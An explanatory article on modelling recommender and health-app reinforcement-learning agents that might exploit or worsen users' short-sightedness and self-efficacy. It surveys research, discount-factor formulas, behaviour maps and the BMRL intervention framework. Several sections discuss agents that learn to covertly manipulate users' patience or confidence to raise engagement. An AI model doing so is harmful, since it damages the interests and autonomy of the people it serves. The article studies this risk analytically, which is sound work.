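# Reinforcement-learning agents that manipulate users' myopia and confidence: how such manipulation is modelled and measured

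## What does it mean for an AI system to manipulate a user's short-sightedness or confidence?

Many apps use software that learns from each person's reactions what to show them next. Such software can be built with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. If the score measures engagement (observable use, such as clicks, time spent, return visits or approving feedback), the system may score higher with users who care little about the future, or whose confidence in what they can achieve has become inaccurate. Researchers study this possibility by modelling the user as a decision-maker with a few adjustable traits and asking what a learning system will do if it can change them. The models that include both patience and confidence were developed for health apps, to help patients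 keep going with treatment. The case for worry therefore rests partly on using these models in reverse, to study how a system could reduce users' patience or distort their confidence.

Suppose a man is learning the piano to play at his sister's wedding in thirty weeks, and he practises most evenings. The software that picks videos in an app on his phone earns a point for every minute he watches. Clips that entertain him within seconds keep him watching, so the software shows him more of them. Two months later, he has stopped practising. He might explain that the wedding is a long way off, or that he was never going to be any good.

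It is hard to tell from outside whether the software offered him something tempting without changing his patience, or whether two months of quick payoffs made him less patient about the piano and everything else.

Courts have begun to hear roughly similar complaints. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user with addictive design features (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict concerned the design of the products. Whether a learning system can alter a person's patience or confidence is a narrower question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

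### Reinforcement learning in brief

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In the piano case the agent is the software that picks the videos. Its state might hold the time of night and the last twenty clips, its action is the next clip, and its reward is minutes watched. The man is part of the environment, and this causes the problem, because reinforcement learning is a method for steering the environment towards states that yield reward, which here includes steering him.

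Researchers usually model such a set-up formally as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview of the field, defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward over time.

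The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose each step is a week and playing at the wedding would be worth 100 to the man if it were tonight. With a discount factor of 0.95, a wedding thirty weeks away is worth about 21 to him now. With 0.85, it is worth less than 1, so he would choose almost any pleasant evening over it.

When software serves a person, the user and the software agent have separate discount factors. The user's, γ_user, sets how much the user cares about future outcomes. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure a user's myopia, or short-sightedness, with lower values meaning greater myopia. The agent's, γ_agent, sets how far ahead the software plans. An agent with a high γ_agent could in principle spend weeks making a user short-sighted.

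The designer chooses the reward. Sutton and Barto's chapter warns that it has to match what the designer wants done. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Rewarding minutes watched carries the same risk. Minutes are easy to count, and people often do watch more of what they like, but the count can be the same for an evening a viewer enjoyed and one they regret.

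### Exploiting a weakness, worsening it, and changing a user who agrees

An agent can exploit a weakness that the user already has, make that weakness worse, or change the user in a way that the user would endorse. These are easy to confuse because all three change the user's behaviour. A thought experiment in which the man loses his phone for a month helps to distinguish them. If the app only exploited his impatience, he should drift back to the piano. If it made him less patient, he should stay impatient for a while, and about other things too, although broken habits would make the results harder to interpret in practice. A change in a trait that outlasts the interaction that caused it is called a durable effect.

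Exploitation alone can do a lot of harm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who goes only by the guest's behaviour will refill it in either case.

Their model gives the user two parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item there is a probability *p* that system 1 wants another, in which case the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content. System 2 gets a say only when system 1 has lost interest. It draws an average value *v* from each item for as long as it still wants content, and after each item it goes on wanting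 more with probability *q*. Every item also costs the user *W*, the worth of whatever else he could have been doing. The average session then lasts

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items,

and the user's average net gain from it is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The second term in each formula covers the stretch after system 2 has had enough, when system 1 is still reaching for the next item. If the net gain would be negative, system 2 sees this coming and the user never opens the app. Now set *v* to 3, *W* to 1 and *q* to 0.5, and let the platform raise moreishness while everything else stays put:

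| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session (items) | User's net gain per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises in this example, engagement triples while the value of the visits to the user falls to zero, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net gain of zero. They assume that the platform's operators want users to be happy and mistake long sessions for a sign that they are. If the more tempting content is also more valuable to system 2, engagement and welfare rise together at first and then diverge, and session lengths alone do not show where.

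The user is the same in the top row and the bottom one, and just as impulsive in both. The platform has moved to content that appeals to his impulses.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends this two-part user with a discount factor and adds an algorithm that infers the user's type from each response. System 2 can now turn down tempting items to signal its true preferences, but this means giving up some enjoyment today. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Users can steer the algorithm only if they look beyond a critical horizon; otherwise, it steers them. An easy way to signal disinterest, such as one extra click, shortens the critical horizon considerably. The users' interests stay fixed throughout the session, so this is still exploitation, but the result hints at why worsening might benefit such an algorithm.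 If it could also lower its users' patience, fewer of them would look far enough ahead to resist it. This last step is an inference, since Shirali's algorithm cannot lower users' patience.

An AI system can exploit a user's beliefs as well as his impulses. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, each of high or low quality. The user normally discovers a low-quality product's faults sooner or later, but some of these products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive surface hides their faults until the gloss wears off. One example is a mobile game that lets newcomers win early. The user knows that gloss exists and updates his beliefs sensibly, but he doesn't realise that the platform can use data on many people like him to predict which products will look glossy to him. He therefore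 takes a run of trouble-free purchases as stronger evidence of quality than it is.

The outcome depends on how fast the gloss fades. If it fades quickly, promoting glossy products earns the platform little, and its extra knowledge leaves users better off than before. If it fades slowly, profits rise and users lose, and a wider range of products makes things worse because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from. In this model, the user's beliefs about products change, but his patience and his opinion of his own abilities do not. So a rise in engagement and a fall in welfare are not enough to show that an agent has made anyone more short-sighted or less sure of himself.

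The claim that an agent worsens a user's short-sightedness or confidence is stronger, and it needs a model in which the trait can change. In the piano case, what the agent showed the man would have to lower γ_user or move his estimate of his chances away from his true chances. In the closest models, the agent changes traits to help the user. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical-therapy patient who wants a working shoulder but has such a low discount factor that the unpleasantness of today's exercises always outweighs that goal. The agent can briefly raise the discount factor, perhaps by guiding the patient to imagine the future vividly. It can also make the exercises feel less of a burden, or do nothing. It earns reward when the patient reaches the goal, loses reward when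 the patient gives up, and loses a little each time it intervenes.

The therapy model would describe the piano case if the agent's goal were minutes watched instead of recovered shoulders, and if the agent could lower the discount factor as well as raise it. Nofshin and colleagues do not adapt the model this way. They also assume that each effect wears off by the next step, whereas the man's friends would worry about a lasting loss of patience.

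The therapy agent seems benign because the goal belongs to the patient. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has to change what students believe to be useful, and a person can meaningfully consent to that. Approval is harder to interpret when the agent changes a person's patience. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A man who has lost his patience may well approve, because he no longer cares much about the wedding. For this trait, the earlier answer looks like the safer guide.

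### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation between people. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions differ (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but do not try to settle on a definition for machines.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers formalize this with causal diagrams, in which they look for a path from the agent's action to its reward that runs through the person. The piano app has an incentive to wear down the man's patience if its clips can make him less patient and he would then watch more. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. No single clip will get anyone addicted, so an agent that looks one clip ahead has little to gain from wearing down his patience, while an agent that plans over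 months may have a lot to gain. Even an agent with this incentive may never learn to act on it if it has too little data or training.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" if observers can make sense of its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning towards some objective. This definition is deliberately minimal. It makes no claim about an inner life, and they leave responsibility with the designers. It is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a run of addictive clips that an agent happens to serve while trying things at random. One test they discuss is to change how the agent's actions affect the world and see whether its policy adapts. For example, the piano app could be retrained on a simulated man whose patience no clip can change. If it served exactly the same clips, its choice of clips never depended on changing his patience, and the charge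 would be exploitation rather than manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and accept, and from coercion, which they know about but do not accept. The man knows that the app recommends videos, but he almost certainly has no idea that quick payoffs might alter how he weighs the coming year. How unaware someone must be for influence to count as manipulation is an open question, but manipulation can depend on users being unaware. In the glossy-products model, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fully rational users could treat any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then make no use of its information about them.

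Although the man has lost something he cared about, whether the app harmed him depends on a comparison. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this definition, someone has to decide what "without it" means, which could be no app at all, a rival's app, or the same app with clips in random order. The man's earlier self is a poor benchmark, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many adults give up the piano without an app's influence.

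An agent can score high on several of these axes without anyone at the company intending it. A designer who picks minutes watched as the reward has made no decision about anyone's patience, but training strengthens whichever choices came before long sessions, including any that worked by affecting the man's patience. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that learns to draw people into a long video series, which they finish because of the hours they have already spent on it.

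A system can learn to manipulate users without reinforcement learning. If engineers keep retraining and retuning a system that predicts only short-term responses, and keep the versions that earn more, they can select for slow manipulation without noticing. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues observed that several large platforms seemed to be considering long-term metrics and reinforcement learning, a move that began partly as a way to reduce clickbait. This would give an agent more time to influence a user. They concluded that without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without being told to.

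### What "confidence" refers to

Short-sightedness has a fairly settled meaning in this research, but confidence has several meanings, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The formal models deal with a person's belief in his own ability to succeed, which psychologists call self-efficacy. Ankile and colleagues represent it as p_user, the user's perceived probability that an action will have its intended result. For the man at the piano, p_user is how likely he thinks it is that an evening's practice will bring him closer to playing the piece. If it is low enough, he won't practise, however patient he is.

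Calibration is how closely a belief matches the facts. In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the true probability that a user's effort leads to progress, p_world, is 0.6. A user who puts it at 0.1 is underconfident, and one who puts it at 0.9 is overconfident. Encouragement can therefore improve or worsen calibration. Raising a user's estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 brings it closer to the true value, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 moves it further away. Psychologists also study calibration where no action is at stake, for instance by comparing how sure people are of their quiz answers with how many they got right.

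Certainty of opinion is how sure someone feels that a view is correct. A man might feel sure, for example, that a tax will fail and that his sister is marrying the wrong person. Often there is no known probability to compare this feeling with. A chatbot that agrees with everything he says might make him more certain of both opinions without changing his belief that he can learn the piano.

Much of the evidence from real people concerns this general kind of calibration, or how certain people are of their opinions. An experiment showing that people are surer of their views after using a chatbot measures a change in confidence, but it doesn't measure p_user, which is the quantity an agent can change in the models.

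## How are short-sightedness and confidence written into a model of a user?

To predict how a loss of patience or confidence would affect someone, researchers need a model that takes both traits as numbers and turns them into a decision. A Harvard group developed one in three papers. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Eura Shin and colleagues, sets out the user model. Ankile and colleagues then worked out which combinations of the two traits lead to which behaviour, and Nofshin and colleagues published the neatest version of the underlying formula. All three papers treat the user as a reinforcement-learning agent, though an unusual one because it plans but never learns.

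### A good planner with the wrong numbers

The model uses two MDPs, one for the real world and one for the world as the user sees it. The user works out the best policy for the world he sees, but the real world determines the results. Ankile and colleagues let the two MDPs differ only in the discount factor and the chance of success, so the user sees the states, the available actions and the rewards correctly.

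Such a user reasons correctly, but about the wrong problem. If he gives up on something he could have achieved, a modeller can identify the parameter responsible. This makes the approach attractive for health apps. Two patients may skip the same shoulder exercises, one because he is impatient and the other because he doubts that they work. A graph of his progress might persuade the doubter but not the impatient patient.

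Shin and colleagues model the patient's situation as a line of states that ends at the goal. If he exercises, he moves one state forward with probability p_world and otherwise stays where he is. If he skips, he may drop out for good, with a probability of 0.1 per step in their experiments. Exercising has a negative reward, reaching the goal has a positive one, and dropping out may have either. When he plans, he uses p_user in place of p_world, so the true probability does not affect his decisions. A patient with a p_user of 0.1 may therefore skip exercise even when p_world is 0.7.

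Researchers have long used the discount factor to measure short-sightedness in real people. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014), a review that all three Harvard papers cite, gathered 112 studies comparing people's discount rates with their health or habits. Smokers discount future money more steeply than non-smokers, by a moderate 0.57 standard deviations in a meta-analysis that the review cites. Other modellers also use γ to represent short-sightedness. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) simulated an agent choosing between food and a drug followed by a punishment. The agent sought the drug more often as γ fell from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.6.

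### The value of carrying on

Suppose the man at the piano still has three passages to master. Each week he either practises, which is tedious and worth *B* = −1 to him, or gives up, which is worth 0. He believes that if he practises for a week, he will master the next passage with probability *p* and otherwise make no progress. Playing the whole piece is worth *G* = 10 to him. Let *V*(δ) be the value he puts on carrying on when δ passages remain, where γ and *p* are his own γ_user and p_user.

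A week of practice costs him *B*. A week later he has either one passage fewer to learn or the same number as before:

*V*(δ) = *B* + γ[*pV*(δ − 1) + (1 − *p*)*V*(δ)], with *V*(0) = *G*.

Solving for *V*(δ) gives *V*(δ) = *xV*(δ − 1) + *B*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), where *x* = γ*p*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). Repeating this step δ times and adding up the costs gives

*V*(δ) = *G*·*x*^δ + *B*·(1 − *x*^δ)/(1 − γ).

Nofshin and colleagues derive this formula for a user who knows *p*, the true probability of progress. Shin and colleagues replace that probability with the user's own estimate, so in their version *p* represents the user's confidence.

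Here *x* is the share of a reward's value that remains after the wait for one passage. It falls if the man is less patient or expects to need more attempts. The term *B*/(1 − γ) is the value of practising for ever without getting anywhere. *V* is a weighted average of that value and the value of finishing the piece, with weight *x*^δ on finishing.

Suppose the true probability of mastering a passage in a week is 0.6. With three passages left, the formula gives these results:

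| γ_user | p_user | Weight on finishing (*x*³) | Value of carrying on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.0 | Practises |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.11 | −1.2 | Gives up |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.39 | −2.2 | Gives up |

The piano, the piece and the man's talent are the same in every row. With a p_user of 0.6, he gives up once γ_user falls below about 0.78. With a γ_user of 0.9, he gives up once p_user falls below about 0.43. (Shin and colleagues discount the final reward by one step less, which changes the three values to 2.7, −0.5 and −1.8 but none of the decisions.)

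Each trait's tipping point depends on the other trait:

| γ_user | Lowest p_user at which he practises |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

A large change in a trait may have no visible effect, while a small one near the tipping point ends the practice. If p_user is 0.6, a fall in γ_user from 0.99 to 0.8 changes nothing visible, but a further fall to 0.75 makes the user stop. The effect also depends on timing. Both users who give up in the first table would have carried on if only two passages had remained, so a loss of patience that makes a user give up early in a project can leave him still willing to finish if it happens late.

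Errors in the two traits can also cancel out. A man with a γ_user of 0.7 gives up if his p_user is an accurate 0.6, but practises if he overestimates his chances at 0.75. Correcting only his overconfidence, and not his impatience, would therefore make him give up.

Patience and confidence can also only do so much, because neither can exceed 1, as Shin and colleagues point out. A perfectly patient man who is certain to master a passage every week values the project at 10 − δ, so he won't begin if he has more than ten passages to learn. No amount of patience or confidence will help in that case, because the project's costs outweigh its rewards.

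### Behaviour maps

The second table shows the boundary between possible users who practise and those who give up. Ankile and colleagues call a plot of these users a behaviour map. Its horizontal axis is γ_user, its vertical axis is p_user, and the colour of each point shows what a user with those two traits would do. The researchers count policies as the same behaviour if the difference has no practical importance. For example, skipping exercises every Monday counts as the same behaviour as skipping them every Tuesday.

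They drew maps for three simple grid worlds, where an action that goes wrong may send the user somewhere else, whereas in the piano example he stays put. If the user thinks a step will go as intended with probability *p*, he divides the remaining 1 − *p* equally among the other places he could end up.

In the Big-Small world, a small reward lies nearby and a bigger one farther off. For example, a user can save half an hour by skipping today's physiotherapy, or regain the use of an ankle by doing it for months. On the map of user behaviour, a border running from bottom to top separates impatient users, who take the small reward, from patient users, who take the big one. Ankile and colleagues conclude that confidence generally makes no difference to behaviour in this world, and that an app should start by working on the discount factor.

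The Cliff world offers a short route along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safer one. An example is choosing how hard to train after an injury, since a punishing regime might speed recovery or cause another injury. Only users who are both patient and unsure of their control take the safer route, so they occupy one corner of the map of patience and confidence. Impatient users won't wait for the longer route. Confidence matters a great deal for patient users, because those who overrate their control see no reason to take the detour and walk along the edge.

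In the Wall world, the user can go straight through a wall and take a penalty, or follow a longer route without one. As the user's discount factor, γ_user, rises from 0 to 1, the user switches from the detour to the wall and then back to the detour. For example, suppose the user is certain of every step, the reward is 10, the wall carries a penalty of 2 and lies two steps before the reward, and the detour adds four steps. Going through the wall is better when 10γ²(1 − γ⁴) is greater than 2, which is true only for γ between about 0.46 and 0.94. A very patient user takes the detour because the delay hardly reduces the reward's value, while a very impatient user takes it because the distant reward is worth too little to make up for the earlier penalty. An observer who sees someone take the detour therefore can't tell whether that person is very patient or very impatient.

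Ankile and colleagues sort worlds by the number of times behaviour switches along each edge of the map, starting at the low-confidence edge and going anticlockwise. Big-Small scores [1, 0, 1, 0], Cliff [1, 1, 0, 0] and Wall [2, 0, 2, 0]. Formally, two worlds are equivalent if they have the same number of behaviours and a continuous deformation can turn one map's borders into the other's. Several standard test environments are equivalent to Big-Small, including RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or struggle upstream to a large one. Big-Small also stays in its class when the researchers change the width of the grid or the ratio of the two rewards. Designers could then test an approach in a toy world and apply the broad lesson to a complicated one.

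The class of a world can depend on which belief "confidence" refers to. In one gambling world that was tested, the player can either continue one step at a time or finish at once, and each choice has its own odds. Varying the player's confidence in one set of odds puts the world in the Big-Small class, while varying confidence in the other set puts it in the Cliff class.

The edge counts also leave out the slope of the border, which weakens the advice to concentrate on discounting. Suppose practising has no penalty for the pianist, but giving up is worth 1. By the formula above, he continues if 10*x*³ is greater than 1. This requires a γ_user of at least 0.46 when p_user is 1, 0.59 when it is 0.6, and 0.90 when it is 0.1. On a map that starts at a p_user of 0.1, the border crosses the bottom and top edges once each, so the world scores [1, 0, 1, 0], the same as Big-Small. Yet a pianist with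 a γ_user of 0.7 practises if his confidence, p_user, is 0.6 and gives up if it is 0.1.

The original version, with tedious practice and nothing to gain by giving up, falls outside all three classes. Its border runs from the top edge to the right-hand edge, which gives it a score of [0, 1, 1, 0], because every attempt carries a penalty and low enough odds of success will deter even a perfectly patient person. Ankile and colleagues expect that many more classes exist. Confidence seems likely to matter most where the penalty for trying is high or failure is dangerous, and a designer would need to know how high the penalty is and how dangerous failure is before deciding which trait to watch.

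### Users who change their minds

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and a user with a fixed γ_user can't show one. Such a user values tomorrow's $110 at 110γ_user today. Delaying both payments by thirty days multiplies both values by γ_user³⁰, so the user still prefers the same payment.

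Under hyperbolic discounting, a user's preference between two rewards can reverse as they get closer. The model divides the value of a reward at a delay of *d* days by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience, so each extra day matters less the further off it is. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the user prefers $100 now. If both payments are pushed back 30 days, the $110 is worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23, so the user prefers the larger payment.

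Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of discounting into a planner that walks through a small town to get lunch. In one version, Alice prefers the vegetarian café and sets out by the shortest route, but it takes her past a doughnut shop, and when she gets close she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive, because she plans as if her later self will weigh things the way she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in if she passed the doughnut shop, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. The researchers showed these routes to 120 people, along with evidence that the walker liked the café. The explanation people rated highest was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

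Ankile and colleagues borrow this town and find that the choice between healthy and unhealthy food belongs to the Big-Small class. Their users either head for the doughnuts from the start or walk past them, and none sets out for the café and then gives in to the doughnuts on the way. They acknowledge that Evans's planner produces behaviour that no combination of γ_user and p_user can match, and they leave open whether their framework could include it. Nofshin and colleagues also leave hyperbolic discounting to future work.

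A simpler alternative keeps γ but multiplies everything after the present moment by a second factor, β. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) uses a planner of this sort, who counts the cost of the next task in full and reduces the cost of every later one. The pianist practised when his γ_user was 0.9 and his p_user was 0.6. Suppose he keeps those values but also has a β of 0.8, and can put off practice for a week without losing any progress. Starting this week is worth −1 + 0.8 × 3.01, or about 1.41. Starting next week is worth 0.8 × 1.81, or about 1.45, so he decides to start next week. The sums are the same a week later, so if he is as naive as Alice he never starts, although he always intends to.

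The difference between exponential discounters and procrastinators matters for manipulation because people often complain of regret. A user who discounts exponentially and gives up the piano has no broken resolution to regret, since he does what he thinks best at every moment. A procrastinator wants to practise but finds that he hasn't. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting and knew that the procrastinator's p_user was 0.6 would conclude that his γ_user was below 0.78, when it is 0.9. An app that had only exploited his bias towards the present could then appear to have made him care less about the future in general.

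However, Story and colleagues found mixed support for hyperbolic discounting in studies that followed people over time. In one, people often chose the larger, later sum in advance but took the smaller one when it was available immediately. Another found the opposite, and in a third, which ran for several weeks with real money, reversals towards the smaller sum were no more common than reversals away from it. Food choices give better support, as people choose more fruit and less chocolate for next week than for right now. Story and colleagues suspect that many lapses come from changes of state and from cues, such as the sight of a cake, and that habits then sustain them. Such a habit can persist after the person's goals have changed, and neither of a planner's two numbers represents it.

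*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) partly defends the exponential model. Participants valued delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and immediate payments described in an awkward way, such as $50 shrunk twelve times by 4% each time. The second task involves no waiting, and its correct answers follow an exponential curve. People produced much the same hyperbolic pattern in both tasks, but those who felt sure they had chosen well were close to exponential. (This certainty is about a decision already made and is unrelated to p_user.) Much of the hyperbolic pattern in money experiments therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the sums. That makes it easier to justify leaving the pattern out of a model, but a real user who finds the sums hard will still make the mistakes.

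Another possibility is that short-sighted people discount the future normally but don't look very far into it. *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) proposes that people imagine events outwards from the present and ignore whatever lies beyond the point where they stop. It cites a study in which heroin users and a comparison group continued a story about a man thinking of his future. The heroin users' stories reached nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for the other group. Newall and Peacey's model is theoretical, but under it a user could give up because of a short planning horizon rather than a low discount factor. A pianist with a γ_user of 0.9 who looks only two weeks ahead would give up because he foresees tedium and no music, since three passages need at least three weeks. Nofshin and colleagues note that their model leaves out short planning horizons.

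A person also probably doesn't have a single discount factor. Story and colleagues report only weak correlations between how people discount money and how they discount health, and some people would rather have an illness sooner to get it over with. Steep discounting of money is associated with smoking and drug use, but a meta-analysis of 16 studies found an average correlation of only 0.04 between discounting and preventive health behaviour. One study in the review found little or no link with whether patients took their blood-pressure or cholesterol medicine. This is a problem for models meant to help people keep taking their medicine. It seems safer to treat γ_user as a person's patience about one kind of goal than as a fixed trait.

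### What p_user leaves out

Ankile and colleagues equate p_user with self-efficacy, but *Patients’ Expectations Regarding Medical Treatment* distinguishes self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can carry out an action, from outcome expectancy, his belief that the action will work. A patient may be sure that he can do his exercises every day but doubt that they will help his shoulder, or vice versa. Shin and colleagues define p_user as the perceived chance that exercising leads to progress, which sounds more like outcome expectancy. *Self-efficacy beliefs of medical students* adds that self-efficacy concerns a particular task, whereas everyday self-confidence has no specific target.

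The formula doesn't distinguish between these beliefs, because either kind of doubt lowers *p*. A video that makes the man feel clumsy and one that tells him adults can't learn the piano might both lower p_user to 0.3, but a friend trying to restore his confidence would need to know which doubt to address.

With a single *p*, the modelled user also doubts every action equally. Ankile and colleagues note that their version amounts to adding the same random noise to every action, and that *p* could depend on the situation in more complicated ways. Real doubts tend to be less even. A patient might trust himself with ordinary exercises but dread one particular movement. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) distorts the probability of ending up in each situation with one function and the reward with another, so a user's view of the world can be wrong in some places and right in others. The drawback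 of this flexibility is that more functions could explain the same behaviour.

Accuracy may not be the right target for confidence. According to *Academic self-efficacy*, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that the most useful beliefs slightly exceed a person's real abilities, because they keep the person trying when things get difficult. In the model, overconfidence helps only when it offsets another fault, as it did for the impatient pianist who put his chances at 0.75. If a user's discount factor is sound, a false p_user either leaves the choice unchanged or makes it worse. The model holds the true probability of success fixed, so it can't represent confidence that improves a person's chances.

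### A user who never learns

If something persuades Shin's underconfident patient to exercise and he moves forward six times in ten, he still puts his chance of moving forward at 10%. Ankile and colleagues say that a user whose beliefs are far from the truth would reasonably update them, but they don't model this. Nofshin and colleagues also assume that the user isn't learning.

If the modelled user could learn from experience, even crudely, overconfidence could shrink while underconfidence persisted. Suppose the pianist, with a γ_user of 0.9, keeps a tally of good weeks. If he remembers nine good weeks in ten, he practises. After twenty more weeks at the true rate of 0.6, his tally is about 21 in 30, and his confidence has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. If he remembers three good weeks in ten, he gives up and gets no new evidence. Unless he practises just to find out, his confidence will stay at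 0.3. This is an inference from the formula, not a result in any of the three papers, but it suggests that an agent that lowered a user's confidence could do more lasting damage than one that raised it.

Newer models allow the user's beliefs to change. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), a person's internal state changes with what they observe and what the AI system does. The system has to account for both when it plans, and it has to estimate the internal state, which it can't observe. Exact calculation is infeasible because the number of possible internal states grows over time and testing each guess means simulating the person's thinking.

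Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have not verified their user model, and they plan studies with real users. Their main defence is that an app can give the right help without an accurate model of the user. They call two user models equivalent if the same sequence of interventions is best for both. They tested an agent that planned with the simple model on simulated people who departed from it, for example by choosing somewhat at random or by having a discount factor that varied from step to step. When the departures were small, the agent did better than the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests.

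This is a reasonable defence for an app meant to get patients to exercise, because the same reminder might help an impatient patient, a procrastinator and a patient who looks only two weeks ahead, so the app doesn't need to tell them apart. The defence is much less helpful when the app is accused of manipulation, because finding out whether it made a patient impatient requires distinguishing impatience from the other two.

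## How does a simulated environment let an agent change its user?

Simulating manipulation requires an agent whose actions can change the user's traits. The physical-therapy model of Nofshin and colleagues has the clearest such design, which they call Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). To test whether an agent will make a user more impatient, researchers have to change two of BMRL's assumptions.

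### An agent that acts on the user

BMRL has two levels. At one, the patient acts on the world by doing or skipping his exercises. At the other, the agent can't exercise for him, so it acts on the parameters he uses to plan.

The patient moves along the same line of states as in the model of Shin and colleagues, but he may also lose ground when he skips. The agent has an MDP of its own. Its state is the patient's position on the line together with his last action, and it chooses between raising his discount factor, easing the burden of exercise and doing nothing. Its reward depends on whether he recovers or drops out, less the cost of intervening. What happens next depends on two probabilities multiplied together:

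P(*a*, *s*′ | *s*, *i*) = π(*a* | *s*, *i*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the patient's position, *i* is the intervention, *a* is the action the patient then takes, and *s*′ is his next position. The first factor is the patient's policy, and the second is how the world responds to his action. The intervention appears only in the first factor, so the agent can affect the shoulder only through the patient's decision. This makes the design attractive for studying manipulation, because anything the agent gains by intervening must come from a change in the user.

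The agent knows its own reward and sees where the patient is and what he does. It doesn't see his discount factor, how unpleasant he finds the exercises, or his chances of progress, so it has to infer them from his choices. However, different faults can produce the same choices. Nofshin (2025) points out in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* that a patient who discounts heavily and one who sees little value in the goal will both avoid working towards it.

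Having a model of the patient still helps the agent learn much faster. When the simulated patients fitted the model, the agent performed as well as one that knew everything about them within 15 episodes, sooner than any alternative. An agent with no such model needed hundreds of episodes to do better than chance. Learning this quickly would also help an agent find the trait that makes a user easiest to exploit.

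The patient also sees the interventions, but in the model this does not protect him, because his discount factor changes whether or not he understands why.

### When an intervention works

Two of the simulated patients are equally short-sighted, with a γ_user of 0.1, but one finds the exercises much more unpleasant than the other. The best policy for the agent is different for each:

| Steps left to the goal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
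|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High burden (−2) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Raise γ_user |
| Low burden (−0.3) | Reduce burden | Reduce burden | Either | Either | Nothing |

The agent leaves the first patient alone until he is one step from recovery. It helps the second from the start and stops when he can finish unaided. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always follows the same sequence of up to three stages. Far from the goal, the agent does nothing, because no intervention works or because the penalty for intervening would exceed the reward. It intervenes in the middle stage, then does nothing close to the goal because the patient carries on by himself. Any of these stages can be absent.

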